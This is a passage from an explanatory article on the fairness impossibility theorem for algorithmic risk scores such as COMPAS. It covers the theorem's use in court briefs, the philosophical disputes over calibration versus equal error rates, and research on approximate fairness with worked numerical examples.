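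Three papers are too few to show how common these uses were. Gultchin and colleagues noted that each of the two original papers had more than 1,000 citations, and that they knew of no work that directly tried to balance the two families of criteria. They suspected that the theorem's influence was the reason. They object to the one-goal approach because a developer can pick the measure on which a model does well and call the model fair, even if it does badly on the rest.

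### The theorem in legal argument

People have cited the theorem for opposite purposes because it does not determine what a court should do. A defender of COMPAS can use it to explain ProPublica's main finding as a consequence of the base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote that the imbalance "will always occur" under Northpointe's definition when base rates differ in this way. Gultchin and colleagues, who were not defending the company, wrote that its preference for calibration "can only be questioned outside the realm of mathematical reasoning". *Mandating AI Fairness May Come At The Expense Of Other Types* (2018), a post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, used the trade-offs to oppose legal requirements for fair AI.

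Defence lawyers, by contrast, saw the theorem as grounds for challenging COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already upheld the tool's use in sentencing, in a ruling that mentioned the dispute over bias. In January 2017, the Wisconsin State Public Defender announced new research in support of "a racial bias challenge to COMPAS" in *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017). The research supports such a challenge only if unequal error rates are wrong in themselves. Otherwise, Northpointe can reply that any tool with predictive parity would have somewhat unequal error rates, so they do not reveal a fault in COMPAS.

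A commenter on the post took the theorem to mean that COMPAS was less than 60% accurate for minority defendants. The theorem does not establish how accurate any tool is. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS's flags were correct slightly more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

The theorem reached Pennsylvania's highest court in a case about cash bail in Philadelphia. In December 2019, a special master appointed by the court to investigate recommended that the city's magistrates adopt a tool for predicting how defendants would behave before trial. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Upturn* (Davy, 2020), a friend-of-the-court brief from a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the court to reject the recommendation.

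Davy cited both 2016 proofs and correctly wrote that if rearrest rates differ by race, a tool cannot have predictive parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates all at once. He left out the exception for perfect prediction, as most people who write about crime do. He also wrote that a tool with predictive parity will wrongly label Black people as high risk more often than white people, which goes beyond the proofs. The tool used in Broward County did this, but the proofs allow a tool with predictive parity to equalize false positive rates by missing more of the Black defendants who reoffend.

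Davy treated both measures as requirements of a fair system. He defined Northpointe's measure by quoting the *Post* article, whose authors had leaned towards Northpointe. He later wrote that a racially fair system could not also be "well-calibrated" to past data. That conclusion follows from the theorem only if justice requires equal error rates. But if a fair system must meet both requirements, magistrates who judge risk without a tool cannot be fair either, because the theorem applies to them too.

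His other arguments do not depend on the theorem, and they do more to support his conclusion:

- Police arrest Black people more often than similarly situated white people for many minor offences, so a tool that predicts arrests will repeat the disparity.
- Two widely used tools, including COMPAS, predict violence poorly. Of the defendants they flag as most likely to be violent, fewer than 13% are arrested for a new violent offence.
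- In Kentucky, after a change in the law, judges were 10% more likely to override a recommendation against money bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Davy also argued that equalizing the error rates could be unconstitutional. It would probably require a different cutoff for each race, and American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to racial classifications by government. A law-review article, *Reprogramming Fairness*, treats the same incompatibility as an opportunity for race-conscious sentencing tools and proposes equalizing the error rates, on the model of affirmative action in higher education.

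In July 2020, in *Phila Com Bail Fund, et al s v. Arraig Ct Mags*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania sent a list of proposals to the committees that draft the state's court rules. One proposal was to reject all risk-assessment tools in bail decisions, and the justices cited Upturn's brief and two others for it. They took no position on the proposal's merits, so the order is not a ruling on the theorem or on the tools.

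Legal scholars also made both careful and sweeping statements. Davy's brief quotes Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out*, which attributes the unequal errors to different arrest rates when the tool also aims for equal predictive accuracy. But Mayson's section on these trade-offs is headed "the impossibility of race neutrality". Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, read the theorem as evidence of a deeper conflict between ideas of equality and used this in arguing for structural reform of criminal justice.

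### A 2026 essay and the rules for audits

People still state the result without its conditions. Hoze's 2026 essay *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem* opens with the claim that mathematicians have proved that "fairness in algorithmic systems is impossible to achieve". The next paragraphs supply the missing conditions, imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, but the essay then lists the conflicting criteria as calibration, equal error rates and demographic parity. No imperfect tool can meet all three when base rates differ, so the statement is true. It is also misleading, because a reader would naturally conclude that giving up demographic parity makes the other two compatible, when the 2016 theorem rules out that pair under the same conditions.

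The University of Toronto course notes, by contrast, overstate the result by claiming that only one fairness criterion can be met at a time, but withholding scores at random can satisfy both calibration and one of the balance conditions.

Companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google publish toolkits that check a model against several fairness measures. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan explains why such checks cannot provide a minimum standard for every use. If groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs and prediction is imperfect, every model will fail at least one of the simple measures, including in hiring, housing and lending. A regulator or auditor who required a pass on all of them would therefore reject every model, even the best one available.

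Most official rules avoid the problem by not choosing a measure. According to Hoze, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not define bias in computational terms. A 2021 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC states that "it is not possible to guarantee universal fairness" and leaves the term undefined. The US standards agency NIST acknowledges trade-offs in its risk framework and leaves them to be resolved according to the values at stake in each setting. Hoze objects that this leaves the choice to the companies that deploy the systems. The theorem does not require this, since a legislature could choose instead.

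New York City came closest to doing so. Since July 2023 it has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Hoze describes the law as effectively mandating one particular fairness measure. The theorem doesn't prevent a rule like this, because it applies only when a rule requires several measures at once. But researchers who examined 391 employers found that only 18 had posted audit reports, though some of the others may not have used tools that the law covers.

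## 2018–2024: disputes over which criterion matters and whether prediction is the right frame

From 2018 onward, statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars argued about how a court or legislature could justify choosing one fairness measure over another. They accepted the 2016 proofs, but many denied that the proofs show every available option is unfair to somebody. That conclusion follows only if fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Some rejected equal error rates as a requirement, and others thought calibration had little to do with fairness. A few argued that courts should not be asking how fairly a tool predicts at all.

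### One threshold, unequal error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) start from a judge's decision about whether to detain a defendant. Detention does harm, but it can prevent a crime. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining one person does harm, the judge should detain anyone whose risk of offending is at least 50%. If the harms and benefits are the same for every defendant, the threshold is too, and a judge who applies it holds everyone to the same standard.

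That judge will usually have unequal false positive rates. Suppose group A contains 100 defendants, half with a 60% risk and half with a 20% risk. Group B contains the same mix, plus 100 people with a 10% risk, whom police arrested in a crackdown on minor drug offences. The judge detains everyone with a risk of 50% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained (60% risk) | 50 | 50 |
| Released (20% risk) | 50 | 50 |
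| Released (10% risk) | 0 | 100 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 150 |
| Would not reoffend, but detained | 20 | 20 |
| FPR | 33% | 13% |

The judge treated people with the same risk alike, yet the false positive rate in group A is two and a half times the rate in group B. The whole difference comes from 100 people who were never close to the threshold. Economists call a measure "infra-marginal" if it depends on such people. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that infra-marginal measures are a poor test for discrimination, because discrimination appears at the margin, where a slightly different risk would change the decision. They describe a similar crackdown that harms a Black community while lowering its false positive rate.

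Equalizing the rates would require a double standard. To bring group A down to 13%, the judge would have to release 30 of its 50 high-risk members while detaining everyone with the same risk in group B. To bring group B up to 33%, the judge would have to detain about 38 people with a 20% risk, but no one with that risk in group A. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) had already proved a general result in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. If a court counts only the immediate costs and benefits of detention, its best rule is a single threshold for everyone. If it must also equalize false positive rates, its best rule generally uses a different threshold for each group.

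Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated risk thresholds for detaining defendants in Broward County, based on their risk of committing a violent crime. They assumed that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which sets the threshold at 25%. Equalizing false positive rates would then require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (They print these two figures the other way round, but their argument needs this order.) White defendants with risks between 17% and 25% would be jailed despite falling below the original threshold. Black defendants with risks between 25% and 31% would be released, and Black communities would suffer more violence, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

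Calibration alone does not make a score fair. A bank that wants to turn away Black applicants can score everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people because of where they live. This is close to the illegal practice of redlining. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore see the impossibility theorems mainly as showing "incompatibilities between various problematic fairness criteria", not as a limit on fairness itself.

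Their case for a single threshold depends on equal costs and accurate estimates of risk. They concede that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds. They also concede that a bank might use different lending standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and they warn in the 2017 paper that a rule designed only for public safety can produce "stark racial disparities". Unequal false positive rates are therefore weak evidence that a court applies a double standard, but even a single standard may place an unacceptable burden on one group.

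### Coins, rooms and fair procedures

The philosopher Brian Hedden tried to settle the dispute with a case in which nobody could suspect unfairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The predictor ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

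In Hedden's example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FPR | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| FNR | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average score of heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

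The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration within groups. Since the base rates are equal, the 2016 theorems do not explain these violations.

Hedden concludes that none of the ten is a requirement of fairness, because a perfectly fair predictor can fail them all. The ten include predictive parity, Northpointe's preferred measure, so his argument does not help Northpointe. If he is right, Chouldechova's theorem describes a conflict between two things that fairness does not require, and only calibration, among the three conditions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, could still be a requirement.

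Unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, races are not randomly assigned, and race affects the features a tool uses to make predictions. Hedden accepts this, and claims only that no such criterion is necessary for fairness in every case. He allows that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, and that even a fair predictor may do enough harm to justify changing or abandoning it. Where possible, though, he would rather remedy the harm through other policies. He gives the example of a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers, which a government could keep while cutting taxes for low earners.

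One reply, published in summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, grants that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most current systems and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. This is compatible with the coin case, which shows that the criteria are not always necessary but leaves open whether they are necessary in a particular use such as sentencing.

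Long reaches a similar conclusion from a view of fair procedure that emphasizes holding everyone to the same threshold. In one of his examples, a teacher grades different sections of a course by the same standard. The teacher will probably make more mistakes in a section full of borderline students than in one where most papers are clearly good or clearly bad. A student with the wrong mark can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher favoured the other section. Likewise, if COMPAS wrongly flagged a Black defendant, it would also have flagged a white defendant with the same score. Long thinks a fair procedure does require calibration, because otherwise the same score would stand for different risks in different groups, and the same cutoff would hold them to different standards.

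But everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that means the same thing across one set of groups may not across another. In Broward County, COMPAS scores meant nearly the same thing for Black and white defendants, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that they did not for men and women. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men, and women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A woman could therefore object to her score on Long's own grounds, even if the tool were perfectly calibrated by race. Wisconsin deals with this by using separate tools for men and women. No imperfect tool can be calibrated for every possible group, so anyone who makes calibration the test of fairness must also say which groups count.

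Fixing the problem can also mean giving up blindness to group membership. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins about which people know only that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. Only a score based on the room is calibrated. He would base the score on it, though he acknowledges that this might be a real dilemma.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether even calibration is a requirement of fairness. He argues that people do not assume an uncalibrated assessment in ordinary hiring is unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why they should judge an algorithm differently.

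### Belief and action

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) that the two kinds of measure serve different purposes. In her view, equal predictive accuracy helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge does, which depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

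She gives the example of a mother who found a bat in her house. The doctor thought her baby was very unlikely to have rabies but recommended treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal, whereas the two possible errors in a civil case are about equally bad.

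Hellman then imagines a medical test taken by 100 Greens and 100 Blues. A positive result is correct about 75% of the time in both groups, so a doctor can be equally confident in a positive result for either group. But the test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and only 8% of healthy Blues, and it misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. This ratio is 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues, and in ProPublica's table it is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. Such a difference might mean that whoever built or used the tool was more willing to make one kind of mistake about one group. Hellman does not consider the difference unfair in itself, but she sees it as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

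An unequal ratio can wrongly suggest unfair treatment. The ratio is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B, although the predictor treats everybody alike. In the drug crackdown example, a judge who uses a single threshold has a ratio of 1.33 for group A and 0.33 for group B. So the ratio does not reliably show a decision-maker's priorities, but Hellman's more modest claim, that an unequal ratio calls for investigation, still holds.

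Corbett-Davies and Goel set a single threshold for all groups according to how much harm each kind of error does. They agree with Hellman that an accurate forecast does not by itself determine what to do, so the distinction between belief and action is not an argument against a single threshold. The remaining dispute is whether an error does the same harm whichever group it affects.

Hellman also doubts that unequal accuracy is unfair between groups. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge better than men's. Whether it is unfair to men depends on whether its mistakes give them marks that are too low, too high, or some of each. A well-prepared man may lose the chance to stand out from less prepared men with the same mark, but a well-prepared woman loses the same chance if nobody knows which papers men wrote.

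Hellman proposes making tools more accurate, if necessary by letting race affect how they use other information. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race this way. Hellman argues that only some uses of racial classifications trigger strict scrutiny, and that this one may well be lawful.

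### Who pays for the uncertainty

Another defence of error rates is that they show who is harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova had calculated how unequal false positive rates lead to longer average sentences for Black defendants who do not reoffend. Raghavan quotes the computer scientist Nathan Srebro making a similar point, that the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. When a court chooses to act on an unreliable forecast, the people harmed by the forecast's errors had no say in that choice.

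Hardt, Price and Srebro added that a developer who must equalize error rates has a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors.

Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this on Broward County's records of violent crime. Their model was slightly better at ranking Black defendants than white ones. It gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. Yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers could equalize the rates by merging high-risk and low-risk Black defendants and giving them all the same average score, but the model then ranked Black defendants correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A rule that requires equal false positive rates could therefore give developers a reason to discard information.

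This is a serious problem for the argument about incentives, but a less serious one for the argument about burdens. Needless jailing harms a person whether or not the developer had good data. The false positive rate is still an awkward measure of that burden, since the judge in the crackdown example needlessly detains 20 people from each group. The number of needless detentions per member of each community would measure it more directly, though it would also depend on how many people the police arrest.

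### Arrests are not offences

These arguments rely on arrest records, which Chouldechova had warned are an imperfect measure of crime. Hellman points out that the US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the law with figures showing that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because police might have arrested reckless young men while young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

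Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence. Officers police one group more heavily and arrest 30 of its offenders, but only 20 of the other group's, so the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. The 2016 theorems then rule out an imperfect score that meets all the criteria for arrests, but not one that meets them all for offences, because the true base rates are equal. A score calibrated to arrests would average 0.3 in the more heavily policed group and 0.2 in the other.

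The proof remains valid under this objection, but its condition, that rates differ between groups, may not hold for actual offending, which is what courts want to predict. No one has complete records of offences, so the objection cannot establish that offending rates are equal, and the true gap might even be larger than the recorded one.

Many researchers respond by predicting only arrests for violent crime, which they believe depend less on police discretion. The gap in Broward County remains on this measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They take this as a sign of a real difference produced by past discrimination, and think it misleading to call a tool unfair for detecting that difference.

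The quality of the records also affects the case against error-rate balance. Raghavan cites work by Blum and Stangl, who found that requiring more equal error rates can make decisions more accurate if the data are biased in certain ways. Anyone who rejects that requirement for the sake of accuracy must therefore have some confidence in the records.

### Changing the question

Other critics thought the argument gave too much weight to formulas. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a "formalism trap", the mistake of treating a mathematical definition as a full account of a social concept such as fairness. They argued that fairness also depends on procedure and context, and that people can legitimately contest what it means. For example, the measures in the 2016 theorems would not distinguish between two courts with identical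 error rates and PPVs, even if only one allowed defendants to see their scores and correct mistakes in them.

If Selbst and colleagues are right, a conflict between fairness formulas does not by itself show a conflict within the concept of fairness. But a formula can be useful without capturing the whole concept. Raghavan suggests using fairness measures to detect serious problems rather than to certify a tool as fair. Somebody would still have to judge which warnings matter, since almost every tool will fail at least one measure.

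Green, who had earlier used the theorem to argue for structural reform, proposed what he called an escape from it in a 2022 article. He objects that debates about fairness focus on a single decision and take everything around it for granted. He would first identify the inequality at issue and the reforms that might reduce it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. On bail, this could mean asking why so many people are in jail before trial instead of which of them to release. Fairness measures would matter only to the extent that they served such reforms, so a conflict between them would not prevent reform.

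Bernard Harcourt had made the related proposal in *Against Prediction* that courts should punish people for what they have done, not for what they might do. Chouldechova's identity would still hold for such a court's decisions, but the PPV would no longer be of interest because the court's sentences would not be meant as forecasts.

Raghavan sees practical limits to Green's approach. Deciding which inequalities to address, and how, is a political task. A government can at least attempt it democratically, but a private company may lack both the expertise and the incentive. Reform is also slow. Judges have to decide about defendants in the meantime, and the theorem applies as long as they rely on forecasts to do so.

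Mayson would keep the forecast but change how courts respond to it. She argues that they should stop confusing risk with blame and treat a high score as a sign that someone needs support. Barabas and colleagues similarly want researchers to find out what causes a person's risk and what help would reduce it.

Raghavan replies that a prediction of need is still a prediction, so the theorem applies whatever the court does with the scores. Suppose Broward County had used the same scores to offer housing or drug treatment. Among defendants who had no new arrest, it would have made the offer to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, it would have offered nothing to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. The disparities are the same size as before, but the more harmful mistake is now to leave someone without help, so the disadvantage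 falls on white defendants.

Raghavan adds that people may find such disparities less troubling when the purpose is to help. That seems right where the help is voluntary and plentiful, since an unnecessary offer of housing does far less harm than an unnecessary month in jail. It is less clear where places are scarce, because each unnecessary offer may take a place from someone who needs it. And if a court orders treatment and jails people who miss appointments, a high score can again lead to punishment. The theorem still applies to Mayson's proposal, but the proposal can reduce the harm from the errors that the theorem shows are unavoidable.

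### No consensus

Raghavan, a co-author of one of the original proofs, reviewed these debates in 2024 and reported that "no consensus has emerged" about which measures matter most. Specialists in risk assessment had mostly settled on calibration, while philosophers were divided. By his account, Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer depends on whether a lack of calibration leaves one group worse off than another. Some researchers had begun asking members of the public which measures they cared about, and others were looking for technical compromises. Raghavan concluded that decision-makers must take a position on what fairness means in their own setting, and he did not endorse a particular measure himself.

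The main participants' views are closer than these disputes suggest. Hedden accepts that using a fair predictor can be wrong, Hellman accepts that unequal error ratios are not unfair in themselves, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold is sometimes the wrong policy. None of them thinks error rates alone can settle whether a tool is fair. They differ more over what to do when an accurate forecast leads to worse treatment for an already disadvantaged group.

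In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), the economist Maximilian Kasy gives a different reason for moving beyond these measures. He argues that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. By that standard, a lender that maximizes profit is unbiased even if its decisions widen racial inequality. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups.

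Technical researchers still raise the objection to equal error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls calibration "clearly a desirable condition" but expresses doubt that equal false positive and false negative rates are also desirable, and lists inframarginality among its reasons.

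## 2020–2026: what is possible when exact equality is not required

The choice between calibration and equal error rates would matter less if a tool could come close to both. From 2020 onward, several research teams accepted the 2016 proofs but tried to get close to both by changing one of their assumptions. Some allowed small differences between groups. Others required a tool's scores to be calibrated, but required equal error rates only for the decisions based on those scores. Others assumed that people's behaviour, and therefore the base rates, could change in response to the tool. Every method has drawbacks.

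### A tolerance of five points

Take the Broward County base rates, 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants, and suppose that a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 46% and 28%, a gap of 18 points. Now let the tool differ by five points on the first two measures, with a PPV of 65% and a false negative rate of 40% for Black defendants. For every 1,000 Black defendants, the results are:

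| | Same PPV and FNR as white defendants | Five-point differences |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 60% | 65% |
| FNR | 35% | 40% |
| Reoffenders missed | 180 | 206 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 223 | 166 |
| FPR | 46% | 34% |
| Gap from white defendants' FPR | 18 points | 6 points |

Allowing two small differences removes two-thirds of the gap. The tool flags 57 fewer people who would not reoffend and misses 26 more who would. A more accurate tool could bring the groups within five points of each other on all three measures. With PPVs of 70% and 65%, and false negative rates still at 40% and 35%, the false positive rates would be 27% and 23%.

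The direction of the differences matters. If the PPV and the false negative rate were each five points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants, their false positive rate would rise to 61% and the gap in false positive rates to 32 points. A rule that tolerates small differences therefore has to limit the differences in all three measures.

The identity shows only which rates are consistent with each other. A tool can reach those rates only if the available information separates people who will reoffend from those who won't well enough. COMPAS could not have reached the rates in this example, which require missing only 35% of the white defendants who had a new arrest, with a PPV of 60%. It missed 48%, with a PPV of 59%. To miss fewer, the county would have had to flag some white defendants with low scores. Only 29% of white defendants with low scores had a new arrest, so flagging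 enough of them to reach 35% would probably have lowered the PPV well below 59%.

Somebody also has to justify the five-point difference. A judge may not care whether a flag is right 60% or 65% of the time, but the 26 additional missed reoffenders may have victims. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether avoiding 57 wrong flags is worth missing those 26 people.

### The approximate theorem of 2016

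The approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues does not rule this example out, because its limit on the gap between base rates loosens quickly as the tolerance grows. They measure tolerance as a relative error, so a difference of five points can be large. For example, a false negative rate of 40% is 14% higher than one of 35%. At a relative tolerance of 20%, their formula restricts only groups whose base rates differ by more than about 94 points.

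Their conditions are about calibration and average scores, so the percentages do not convert exactly into PPVs and error rates. Still, the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, which is consistent with an example where the tolerance is five points.

Gultchin and colleagues proved an approximate theorem for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose that both the predictive values and the error rates are nearly equal across groups. Then either the groups' base-rate odds are nearly equal, or the tool is nearly always right in both groups, or it is nearly always wrong in both. (A tool that is always wrong treats the groups equally, and becomes perfect if somebody reverses its predictions.)

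They wanted a result about accuracy because the 2016 version measures prediction by the average score of the positives, which can be high even for a poor classifier. Suppose a group has 99 positives and 2 negatives, and a tool flags one positive and one negative. The tool classifies only 2 of the 101 people correctly. But if each person's score is the share of positives among people with the same prediction, the positives' average score is 0.985, because almost everyone in the group is positive.

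Gultchin and colleagues also present the theorem as showing that a fairly accurate classifier can keep both kinds of gap small. They proved only the converse, but a simple argument supports the claim. If a tool is right at least 95% of the time about positives, negatives, flagged people and unflagged people in each group, none of these rates can differ between groups by more than five points. COMPAS was right about only 52% of the white defendants who had a new arrest. The theorem gives no usable number for a tool like that because its constants are unspecified.

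### Counting the combinations that remain

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied how much tolerating some difference between groups widens the options for meeting several fairness conditions at once. They argue that the people who use these tools rarely need exact equality, and that a difference of 2%, 5% or even 10% in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. Their "fairness region" is the set of combinations that meet every condition within the tolerance.

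They began with accuracy in place of PPV, because this gives a simple formula. If the base rates differ by *d*, and each measure may differ by up to *t*, the region's share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates is

4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*²

as long as *t* is no more than half of *d*. With a base-rate gap of 12 points and a tolerance of 5 points, the region covers 97% of all pairs.

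This figure has little bearing on the 2016 conflict, because replacing PPV with accuracy removes the impossibility. A tool that misclassifies 30% of the positives and 30% of the negatives in every group is 70% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates, so it meets all three conditions exactly. The region also includes useless tools, such as one that flags half of each group at random.

Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for the harder case, which uses PPV. They had a computer count the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity, in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, combinations existed only where the base rates were equal, as the 2016 theorems require. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a ten-point tolerance. With a five-point tolerance, many combinations remained for base rates up to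 20 points apart, with more at higher PPVs. These combinations, which they call "feasible models", are only sets of consistent rates, like the Broward example.

They then used five real datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and an American census survey. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For each pairing, an optimization program tried to select a fixed share of the people, as a school with limited tutoring places would. Three in ten of those selected had to be false positives, and each group's PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group.

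The program found a suitable list at every size for 15 of the 32 pairings and at some sizes for another 14. It found none for the other three. Bell and colleagues conclude that fairness on several measures is "much more attainable than previously believed."

The program, however, had access to the true outcomes, so it could choose exactly which positives and negatives to put on the list. No lender or school can do this in advance. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable list exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce one. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites their experiments as evidence that impossibility results "often overstate practical tradeoffs", although the experiments did not test what a trained model can do.

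The tolerance was also generous. If the PPV is 70% in the reference group, it can be anything from 56% to 84% in another. The lower bound resembles the four-fifths rule in American employment discrimination law. As *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains, that rule treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. But the rule is about selection rates, so it does not show that an equally large difference in PPV is acceptable.

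### Short lists and rare outcomes

Bell and colleagues found that suitable lists were often easier to find when the program could select fewer people. They explain that a well-calibrated tool has a higher PPV when it selects only the highest-scoring people, and that a higher PPV leaves more combinations available. That may be true of real tools, but it cannot explain their experimental result, because the experiment fixed the share of mistakes at 30% for every list.

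Another explanation is that a short list misses nearly everyone who needs help, so the false negative rates are high in both groups and can't differ much. Suppose a school has 1,000 students, of whom 500 need tutoring, half of them in each of two equal groups. It has 50 places, and 35 go to students who need one. Even if all 35 were in the same group, the false negative rates would be 86% and 100%, a gap within the experiment's tolerance. The condition on PPV would still rule out such a lopsided list, but the condition on false negatives has almost no effect.

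Differences in base rates were easier to accommodate when the outcome was neither rare nor nearly universal. In the German exam, 27% of rural students and 9% of urban students had the outcome, and no suitable list of any size existed. In a census task about travel time, the gap was slightly wider, with base rates from 49% to 69% across racial groups, yet suitable lists existed for up to 55% of the people. Base-rate odds help to explain this, since the odds for rural students were almost four times those for urban students, while the highest odds in the travel task were only 2.4 times the lowest. A gap in percentage points is therefore a poor guide to how severe the conflict will be.

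Dividing people into more groups tends to increase the largest gap. When Bell and colleagues split the census data by both race and sex, the gap in one income task grew from 20 to 30 points, and the longest suitable list shrank from 50% of the people to 35%. But in two of the five census tasks, longer lists became suitable after the split, which one would not expect from their reasoning. They used samples of the larger datasets and report some rounding errors, so the exact ranges may not be reliable.

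### What trained models have achieved

Gultchin and colleagues provide a better test of what is achievable, because they trained models to make predictions. They supplemented the usual reward for accuracy with a penalty equal to the largest gap between groups in any error rate or predictive value, so a model could not improve one measure by making another much worse. They compared this with a common penalty based only on the gap in false negative rates.

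On the COMPAS data, a model without the penalty had a gap of about 20 points in false negative rates. The new penalty reduced that gap to 9 points, and the penalized model had gaps of 4 points in false positive rates and 12 points in PPV. Northpointe's scores had gaps of 20 points in false negative rates, 21 in false positive rates and 4 in PPV. The penalized model is therefore much closer to ProPublica's standard than Northpointe's scores are, but further from Northpointe's standard.

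Results on two other datasets about people were similar. In a survey of American school students, the gap in PPV was 21 points, compared with 27 with the common penalty. When the models predicted income, the gap was 10 points for flagged people and 12 for unflagged. The income results varied widely from one training run to the next.

Every gap stayed below five points on only one dataset, which consisted of images of handwritten digits. Gultchin and colleagues coloured each image red or green and treated the colours as groups. The task was to tell digits 5 to 9 from digits 0 to 4, and the high digits made up 69% of one group and 29% of the other. This base-rate gap is more than three times the one in Broward County, but the model was about 96% accurate and all four gaps were between 3 and 4 points. This fits their theorem, since small gaps on every measure came with high accuracy. Nobody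 can predict crime that well, so the result gives little reason to expect similarly small gaps from a tool like COMPAS.

Bell and colleagues also cite more encouraging work. In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani made false negative rates more equal in four public-policy problems without lowering the PPV. They suspected that any loss was negligible because each programme could help only a limited number of people. This is useful evidence about accuracy, but it does not test the 2016 theorems, because a high overall PPV can still differ across groups. Hsu and colleagues addressed the conflict more directly in 2022, with a method that adjusts a model's outputs to approximately satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values together.

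*The Pokémon Theorem* extends the impossibility to cases where developers alter the data a model uses so that it reveals less about group membership. If base rates differ, completely removing information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict the outcome. Developers can instead remove only part of it, but the wider the gap in base rates, the more predictive information they lose for each gain in fairness.

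### Calibrated scores and equal decisions

A tool can also satisfy calibration and equal error rates exactly, if calibration applies to its scores and equal error rates apply to its decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) proves that if prediction is uncertain and base rates differ, no single output can both mean the same thing in every group and depend on group only through the true outcome. But a court or lender usually has two outputs, a score and a decision made by comparing the score with a cutoff.

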